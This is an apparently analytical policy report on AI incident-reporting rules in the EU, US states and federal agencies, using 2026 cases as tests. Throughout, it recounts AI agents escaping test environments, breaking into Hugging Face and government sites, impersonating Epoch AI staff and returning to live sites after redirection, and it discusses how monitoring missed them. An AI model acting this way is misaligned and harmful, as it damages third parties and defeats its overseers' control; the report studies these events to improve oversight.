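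- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the category for deception can apply before anyone has been hurt.

Since December 2023, US securities law has required companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no deadline in days for the decision, so a company can take three weeks to assess an incident and still disclose it on time.

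The table sets out these rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | In effect | Event and severity | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Not specified | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | July 2025 | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
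| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice from 2 December 2027 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; awareness of the incident for the outer limit | Immediately, and within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
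| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Critical safety incident, as in California | Knowledge or reasonable belief, in New York's bill as first passed | 72 hours |
| US securities rule | December 2023 | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | The company's finding that it is material | 4 business days |

### The October 2026 definitions

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 create no duty to report, but they have the broadest trigger of any US government document on AI incidents. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes a significant uninstructed action that defeats its operator's controls, even if no harm results. A control near miss falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, according to National Law Review.

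Besides hacking, the agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outsiders without permission, makes an unauthorised payment or moves physical machinery. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, but the state laws do not. In California, for example, a developer would have to report a catastrophe that a criminal caused using its frontier model.

The agencies ask companies to fulfil any legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share further information about incidents and near misses. National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will still treat the ten practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A company that ignored them could then face consequences after an accident, but not for missing a deadline, because National Law Review's summary of the practices includes none.

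### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Three of its four incident categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused neither, so Arnold and Llerena tested it against the fourth, which covers deception. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might also have used every means available without trying to hide anything. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This requirement is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

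GovAI reports that California officials concluded the incident fell below the threshold. They probably read the law correctly, but their decision shows that the requirement is circular. To decide whether an event reveals a greater catastrophic risk, the state needs to know how the agents got out, how hard it was and whether they concealed it, which it would normally learn from the report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce such information, not require the company to have it already.

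New York and Illinois would have reached the same result, because they use the same definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours in January 2027 will therefore make no difference for incidents like those of summer 2026, because no one has to report them.

The securities rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face, since neither had publicly traded shares. Even a listed company's duty to report would depend on what the incident meant for its own investors, not on the danger to others. Article 73 did not apply either, because no high-risk system was involved.

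Hugging Face may also have had a duty to report. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that a victim's duty to report a breach of personal data is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. EU and UK law give the victim 72 hours to report after becoming aware of the breach. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. The duty depends on the victim noticing the intrusion, and most of the organisations that agents entered in 2026 did not notice.

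Under the agencies' October definition, by contrast, the breach would clearly have been a control incident. It would have qualified by 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, even though nobody outside the company had yet been harmed.

That leaves the EU's general-purpose AI rules. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach expired on 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before going public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it met the limit if its briefing contained the information specified in the Code. Anthropic identified its three break-ins by 24 July and published on 30 July, so a briefing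 on 29 July would have met the limit, but one on the morning of 30 July would have missed it.

### Whether EU law required the notice

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They dispute whether a break-in of this kind is a serious incident and whether the Act covers a model that is being tested.

Fischer and Presta note that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably was not a "serious incident" under Article 3(49). The Commission has said in non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and Herbosch considers the incident reportable. The Code supports him to some extent, since its five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches would make little sense if they were not reportable. But the Code is voluntary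 and can't widen a duty that legislators defined more narrowly.

OpenAI's filing of a report does not establish that it was required to file one. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this provision makes it easier for a company to report an event that may fall below the threshold.

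Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, says OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm this and that the agents did harmless tasks. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

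Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). When asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. Hennis took this to be a report about the wiki, whereas Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the wiki case. If Regnier meant the Hugging Face report, that could explain the disagreement, but he declined to say when the Commission had received the report he mentioned.

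The wiki also shows a weakness in definitions built around a single event. No single edit did serious harm, and it would be hard to say which day the thousands of edits together became an incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* had criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for this weakness in January 2026. The draft assumes one system and one occurrence, so harm that builds up across many interacting agents may never reach the threshold.

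The other dispute is whether the rules apply during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear what follows when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to the testing phase. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier rejects this and says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official told Punto Informatico much the same and gave Hugging Face as an example.

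The Commission's position is sensible policy, but the Act's text supports it less than Regnier implies. The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission must therefore argue that an escape ends the exemption because of its effects, and it may have to show effects in Europe. In November it was still asking the companies which incidents had occurred there. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to rely on the exemption because they signed the Code, whose commitment on incident reporting covers a model's whole life cycle, as act legal observes. A company that had not signed could rely on the exemption more easily.

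### The AI Office's inquiry

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Both claims come from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the Office found that documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. That is a complaint about the evidence the Office received, not a finding that OpenAI's incident notice broke the law.

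The Office responded with requests for information, the first of which it sent to AI companies on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such a request as a legally binding demand that comes before formal proceedings, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The requests on safety covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

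On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November.

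In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission was making inquiries but had not opened a formal proceeding, found a violation by either company or imposed a fine. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

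Bloomberg's sources suggest the case may centre on whether the companies properly assessed the risks of their internal research. If so, it could end without settling whether OpenAI had to report the breach or how soon a report is due under the "without undue delay" standard.

### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI wants legislators to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that the present rules let important safety failures go unreported, so other developers cannot learn from them. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case, and would base the duty on how much an event could change the government's or public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected behaviour, a sign of advanced capability in biology or hacking, or a failure of a company's security would qualify, even if nobody was harmed.

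On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in a test had taken over an internal server. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied to that incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, one day before the attack on Hugging Face began. An authority would probably not have worked out in one day that Hugging Face was in danger. But having to explain the incident to a regulator by 10 July might have made OpenAI think harder before it restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

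The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad mandatory triggers would bury the important reports and make companies less candid. The first concern has some merit. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would have produced more than 11,000 reports. That estimate is inflated because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. But it covers only one company, and a near miss is a lower threshold for reporting than an incident. The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei told AFP was nowhere near enough.

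However, the objection applies to a rule that would demand a separate, full report on every near miss. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise their reports, and send many of them periodically. If a fast report would interfere with repairs, companies could send a simple notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would even relax the deadlines for events like the Hugging Face breach, because they think only a small group of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response. Relaxing the deadline for such events goes too far, at least for the first notice. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and news of that could not have waited for a quarterly report.

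The EU's Code already contains part of a compromise. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code mentions them three times. Companies must consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update the model report they give the AI Office. Companies therefore have to keep track of near misses but don't have to notify the Office of each one. This keeps the Office from being flooded with notices, but it doesn't warn other developers.

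A workable rule would probably sort near misses by what prevented harm. If a safeguard worked as designed, the company can include the event in a periodic summary. If the agent defeated one or more safeguards and only luck or a late intervention prevented harm, the company should tell the authority within days. Companies would still sort their own events, so the authority would need the power to check their records. To encourage candour, GovAI proposes trying out a safe harbour for companies that report early.

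A wider trigger would still miss events outside the largest companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. An agent built on a small model can still be dangerous because of its tools and freedom. When anyone can download and run a model, its developer may never see an incident, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the businesses that build and run systems based on it.

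### Dangerous capabilities found before any event

None of these rules requires a fast warning about a capability alone. For example, if a developer's testers find that a model due for release next month can break into well-defended software, but the model stays inside its test environment, the finding does not count as a serious incident in the EU, a critical safety incident in California, or a control incident or near miss. CNA likewise concludes that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

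Slower reporting duties do cover a newly discovered capability. Companies that follow the EU's Code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. They must also define tiers of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, so that authorities can prepare. In California, large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that discovers a capability the day after sending a quarterly summary might therefore not report it until the next one, three months later.

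Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary Chinese counterpart, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings that a model is approaching an unacceptable risk. A developer whose model nears one is supposed to add safeguards and oversight before continuing, but neither step requires the developer to alert others.

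The rules also depend on who makes the discovery. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices, according to Matias and Zhang. This is a serious hazard in the ordinary sense, but none of the rules in the table obliged the researchers to tell anyone, because they were not the models' developers and the demonstration was not an incident.

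## What makes developers report quickly or slowly

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, then went at least another 29 without telling Services Australia. The two delays have different causes. Gaps in monitoring and difficulty tracing an agent to its developer delay discovery. Unfinished investigations, legal review, fear of lawsuits or rivals, missing contacts and worry about teaching attackers delay reporting. A deadline mainly affects the second delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

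### Monitoring that misses the event

A test can look normal in the logs while it is going wrong. Irregular, the outside firm that tested Anthropic's models, invented a company for the agents to target in one of its evaluations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the invented name matched a real domain. The firm usually checks for such overlaps, but its first review missed this little-known site. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they tried to get into the real site, which they could reach because the test environment had internet access.

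Someone skimming those transcripts would have seen an agent attacking the target named in its instructions, as intended. The difference was that the traffic left the test environment. An automatic alarm on every unexpected outbound connection would have caught this without any analysis of what the agent was trying to do.

This is harder when there are more runs to search. In tests in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs, most of them from a single sustained line of activity by one agent (UK AISI, 2026). A small team can read 122 records in a few days, but OpenAI had billions of old runs to search, and an automated search mostly finds what somebody thought to look for.

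OpenAI therefore had to choose an order. It began with cases in which its models may have bypassed another organisation's security or made an online service unavailable, and those in which misbehaviour had harmed a third party's site, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*. It notified dozens of organisations as it went. The same commentary cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. With that many cases, how long an affected organisation waits depends partly on when the developer reaches its case. Putting the worst cases first is sensible, but the developer has to look at a case before it can tell how bad it is.

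Some of the evidence is held outside the developer, and two outside organisations found it by looking for it. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reported that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined thousands of requests that had reached a web security service and found agent activity going back to 6 March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated and confirmed activity by OpenAI agents on its sites, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

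These searches work only if the records still exist. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. That would keep records available for a late search, though it would not speed up detection of an event that nobody is watching for.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

A website's logs show requests and the addresses they came from, but not normally which company's model sent them, especially when the agent has routed its traffic through other people's servers.

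On 17 June 2026, AI agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a website of the US Department of Education and, after the site blocked them, tried to break in. The department received notice on 25 September, 100 days later, and found no impact, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026). Transluce thinks the agents were answering a question from a benchmark Google published. Other signs pointed to OpenAI. Neither clue proves who ran the agents, because a company can test its models on a rival's benchmark.

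An agent's description of itself is also weak evidence. One agent allegedly used a temporary email address to apply for access to US Bureau of Economic Analysis data under the name "OpenAI Research", which anyone could have entered.

GovAI wants regulators to require more reliable attribution. Developers could, for example, attach a verifiable identifier to their agents' web traffic or publish the addresses their test systems use. This would help with an agent that strays onto a site through an ordinary connection, but less with one that has escaped through a machine its developer doesn't control. In that case, a victim could send the suspicious addresses and times to all the large developers at once and ask each to search its records. Hugging Face and OpenAI did something close to this by accident when they compared their findings.

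Uncertain attribution is a poor reason to withhold a warning, though. Transluce reported the attempts on Library and Archives Canada to the Canadian government on 28 September without being able to link them confidently to OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The government could check its systems without knowing whose agent it was. The developer's name matters for stopping the agent and deciding who pays, but it can be sent in a second message.

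### Waiting for a finished investigation

In the first few days after a developer learns that its agent has entered someone's system, the investigation usually raises more questions than it answers, such as what the agent copied and whether it left anything behind. Engineers don't want to send a statement they may have to correct, and company leaders don't want to apologise twice. Jason Kwon of OpenAI gave the Australian inquiry roughly this explanation, saying the company had wanted more of the facts first.

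The British tests show that a full account can come long after the first one. UK AISI published its findings a week after the tests ended. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions, disclosed the results of its own review on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report. According to Associated Press, the review found that the model was very difficult to turn away from its attack once it had begun, even after the company told it the developers were real. Other laboratories can learn a good deal from that finding, but the person the model had tried to deceive did not need to wait for it.

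Staged notice removes most of this delay, as long as the first form accepts "unknown" as an answer. OpenAI's rolling notices in September partly followed this approach.

Some first reports will be false alarms, and a small agency may spend a weekend searching its servers for nothing. But a false alarm is easier to recover from than a late report, because a recipient may permanently delete relevant logs while the developer is still investigating.

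### Legal review

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details are as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The more useful a report is, the more closely a company's lawyers will want to read it before it goes out.

Lawyers also have a reason to take over the investigation itself. In the United States, legal privilege can prevent the other side in a lawsuit from demanding communications made to obtain legal advice. McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) warns that companies rarely prepare their existing cybersecurity audits under privilege, which leaves potentially damaging reports open to regulators and litigants. It recommends that the law firm's clients find and fix the gaps before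 conducting the formal audit under privilege. The advice concerns California's new audit rules, not AI incidents, but a company that followed the same sequence after an agent escaped would be repairing its systems and consulting its lawyers while the affected organisation was still unaware of the escape.

No public account of the 2026 cases includes how many days legal review took. Legal review may have taken up part of the 29 days in the Medicare case, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

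A company could shorten this step by having its lawyers approve a one-page template for the first notice in advance and agree that the security team may send it without further permission if it contains only observed facts. The analysis of causes and fault, which carries most of the legal risk, would go through normal review later.

### Rivals, missing contacts and dangerous details

A developer that warns its competitors may reveal that its unreleased model has a new capability, or that a particular safeguard doesn't work. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists trade secrecy among the reasons why regulators know so much less than AI developers. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip. A company that is going public has a financial reason to avoid bad news,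 although its lawyers will also worry about hiding a known problem from investors.

Antitrust law adds a second worry, since competitors who exchange plans about prices, products or release dates risk being accused of collusion. A warning creates this risk if it turns into a discussion about who will delay which model, but it can describe a dangerous behaviour and the conditions in which it appeared without mentioning such plans. Confidentiality terms agreed in advance, as in the Frontier Model Forum, can settle what belongs in a message. No developer is publicly known to have withheld an alert because of antitrust law, so the claim that it slows reporting rests on reasoning alone.

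There is clearer evidence that missing contacts slow reporting. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff opened once a day, and Anthropic spent days trying to reach one of the three organisations its models had entered. After the US government's Super Intelligence Force (SIF) demanded immediate disclosure on 9 October, any developer that wanted to comply had to work out for itself which office to call. On 12 November, SIF's vice chair, Emil Michael, was still describing progress on national standards for how developers should report, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

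The problem grows with the number of recipients. Transluce recorded agents probing sites in at least six US states, and a developer is unlikely to have a working security contact for each office involved. Publishing an emergency address helps only if someone monitors it overnight.

The last worry is that a warning may serve as instructions. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, describes an alarming rise in how fast AI systems are finding weaknesses in old software. Attackers with such tools can find a flaw from even a brief public description.

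That is a good reason to delay publication, but not private notice. The flaw is in the website owner's own system, and the owner is the person who can fix it. A message to other developers can describe the agent's behaviour without naming the site or the weakness. OpenAI did something similar when it published anonymised summaries of its incidents while still notifying the organisations involved. According to thezvi, OpenAI also let those organisations decide whether to disclose. This respects the victims, but it can further delay public disclosure, since an embarrassed agency may also prefer silence.

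### What a deadline can change

If a company knows about an event but is hesitating to report it, a deadline helps whoever wants to send the notice argue against waiting. It also gives lawyers a date by which they must finish. If a company hasn't looked for such events, a deadline that starts when it learns of one may do slight harm, because it gives the company a reason not to look. GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents would therefore have to be introduced with a deadline rather than after it.

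Two incidents in the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack within about two days of tracing it to its own agents, and it told European officials before that. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare incident. OpenAI had signed a European code with a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and no comparable deadline applied in Australia. But Hugging Face had also already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. The difference in speed is therefore as consistent with the effect of publicity as with the effect of deadlines.

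Data-breach notification could provide a better test, because companies there have worked under fixed deadlines for years. A study would need to compare the days from discovery to notice before and after a law took effect, ideally alongside similar companies that the law did not cover. It should also look for notices bunched just before the deadline, which could mean that slow companies had sped up or that quick ones had begun to aim for the last permitted day. And it should check whether companies had started to record their "discovery" later, which would make them look faster without getting notices out any sooner.

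Even a clear result about data breach reporting would have to be applied to AI with care. A company that reports a data breach is normally the victim of an attack on its own systems, and it often holds the evidence. An AI developer may be reporting harm that its own agent did to a third party. In that case, the developer has more to fear from reporting and is less able to examine the damage.

The next large American experiment with reporting rules will also involve reports from victims. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a federal rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, for most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors that include energy, finance and information technology. They would have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would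 add further information as they learned it. The rule is designed to combine an early report with later corrections, a combination OpenAI lacked in Australia. It is unknown how many days the rule will save, and companies may not meet the 72-hour deadline.

### Liability and safe harbours

The SIF began by threatening companies in a statement on 9 October, which said that the task force would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (in Polish). The task force also expected companies to make amends to those they had harmed and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

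Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, stated the principle behind it a week later. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI agents that hack websites, according to MeriTalk. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, said the task force would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to apply existing civil and criminal law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* cites legal experts who caution that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. A developer that reported an escape in October therefore knew it might face consequences, but not what they would be, who would impose them, or under what law.

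Some arithmetic shows why such a threat can backfire. Suppose an incident will cost a company an amount *L* in claims and fines once it becomes known. If the company keeps quiet, there is a probability *p* that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then pays *L* plus an extra penalty *D* for having hidden it. Reporting costs *L*. Silence costs *p*(*L* + *D*) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

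*p*(*L* + *D*) > *L*.

In a hypothetical case where *L* is $10 million and there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $90 million before reporting pays. If the chance is 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5 million is enough. This calculation leaves out reputation, the conscience of the staff and any further damage that an early warning would prevent, all of which favour reporting. Still, it shows why a government that can rarely detect hidden incidents needs either enormous penalties or some way to make reporting cheaper.

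A safe harbour, legal protection for those who report in good faith, lowers the cost of reporting. If it halved the reporting company's costs to $5 million, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of discovery would fall from $90 million to $40 million. A safe harbour therefore makes a weak threat more effective, but the company must still face some penalty for not reporting.

On 12 November the task force recommended liability relief, although accounts differ on who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report. An unnamed official said that the agencies' older standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents may be outdated and may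 discourage companies from sharing information. On this account, the administration, which had earlier threatened AI developers, was now offering them an incentive to report.

The other accounts describe relief for the organisations that AI agents attack. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson's statement, says the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force was encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. These two accounts are consistent and closer to the task force's own words, so they are probably right about the scope. If so, a developer whose agent broke into a bank or power company still faced the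 October threat, although the company itself could expect leniency.

Relief of that kind could still speed up alerts, because a victim that reports early may be the first to reveal that an agent is loose, as Hugging Face was. But the relief does nothing for the developer deciding whether to write to Services Australia. It is also only advice to agencies, and a customer could still sue even if a regulator held back.

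While the task force was discussing new legal assurances for those who report, an existing protection was a month from expiring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields businesses that exchange information about digital threats with each other and with the government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap kept the protections in place until 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, expects companies' lawyers to gain a veto over what they share if the law lapses.

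The safe harbour that GovAI wants to pilot is for developers. The same brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to check that they have fixed them. These measures matter because a company would have no reason to send a detailed report if a vague email were enough to protect it.

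Gailmard and colleagues draw a related conclusion from reporting systems in fields such as health care and transport, arguing that a scheme works only if it fits the incentives of those who must report. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they warn that broad or vague duties can backfire. They would begin by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and keep reporting of lesser harms voluntary. By that standard, the SIF's October statement was badly designed because it covered every incident, named no penalty and offered no protection.

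The main objection to protection is that it leaves the losses with people who had no say in the test. If an agent corrupts a town's records, the town has to restore them, and the residents whose data leaked can't undo the leak. Protection may also weaken the developer's reason to prevent the next escape. EPIC makes a similar argument against a Senate bill on telecommunications security, which it says would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. It calls the bill dangerous when AI is exposing weaknesses so quickly. The task force's advice and GovAI's proposal are separate from the bill, but they raise the same concern.

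The strength of the objection depends on what the safe harbour covers. It could reduce government penalties for a company that reports within, say, 72 hours, and prevent regulators from using the first notice as evidence of fault. Victims could still claim compensation, and the company would lose its protection if it concealed anything or reported late. Victims would benefit, because a town can't claim compensation for a break-in it never learns about.

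Companies may fear private claims most, in which case this narrow version, which protects them only from regulators, will change little. A wider harbour would need another source of compensation, such as compulsory insurance. Nobody has tried either version on AI developers, so GovAI is right to ask for a pilot before a permanent law. The pilot should count the days from discovery to notice, because a rise in the number of reports could just mean that companies were reporting trivial events to get the protection.

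### When the other party will publish anyway

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went looking for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. They twice recognised the copy and went back to the real site.

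Both organisations then published reports on the same day in November. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for firms that run such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. Nobody was harmed, and no regulator required either report.

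Neely, a technology consultant, thinks the two were candid because each was certain that the other would publish. In the arithmetic above, *p* was close to 100%, so even a small penalty for hiding something would make silence the worse choice. Slanting an account is also risky when readers can compare it with another.

He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. An evaluation firm's business depends on trust, so Trajectory may have reported the problem anyway. He also doesn't say how soon Trajectory told Epoch, so the case is better evidence of candour than of quick reporting.

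The larger cases mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim went public and one day after learning it was responsible. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins when a newspaper asked. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic, however, tried to notify three organisations within three days of identifying them. The two it reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have published. Anthropic's staff may have wanted to do the right thing, or they may have expected the story to come out after OpenAI's announcement.

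This kind of pressure costs the government almost nothing, but it works only if the other party knows it was affected, as Epoch did. A town council with one part-time administrator probably wouldn't know, and the developer may be able to guess that. Public money for groups like Transluce, which search for traces of agents across many sites, would make discovery more likely for victims who can't do that searching themselves.

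## Channels among developers

Publicity pressures a developer only after an outsider has noticed an event. A private channel can carry a warning earlier and without informing attackers. Frontier developers have had one since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum. In the summer of 2026, two other groups proposed channels that more organisations could use.

To compare these channels, suppose a university researcher finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models at 8 p.m. on a Friday. Three of the companies belong to the FMF. The fourth doesn't, and its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

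Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and have no established way to distribute their findings. Others report to only one developer.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The FMF spent about a year working out the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. All its members signed it, and the six current ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are parties to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and the information must be of one of three kinds:

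- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who may be behind an attack and how it works;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

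The FMF drew up this list more than a year before agents began breaking into outside companies, and it names jailbreaks but not break-ins by agents. A member whose agent had entered another company's servers would have to describe the behaviour either as a model autonomy capability or as a flaw that compromises the model's intended functionality. Either description would probably be adequate, but a member's security team could not learn from the list that it should share such an event.

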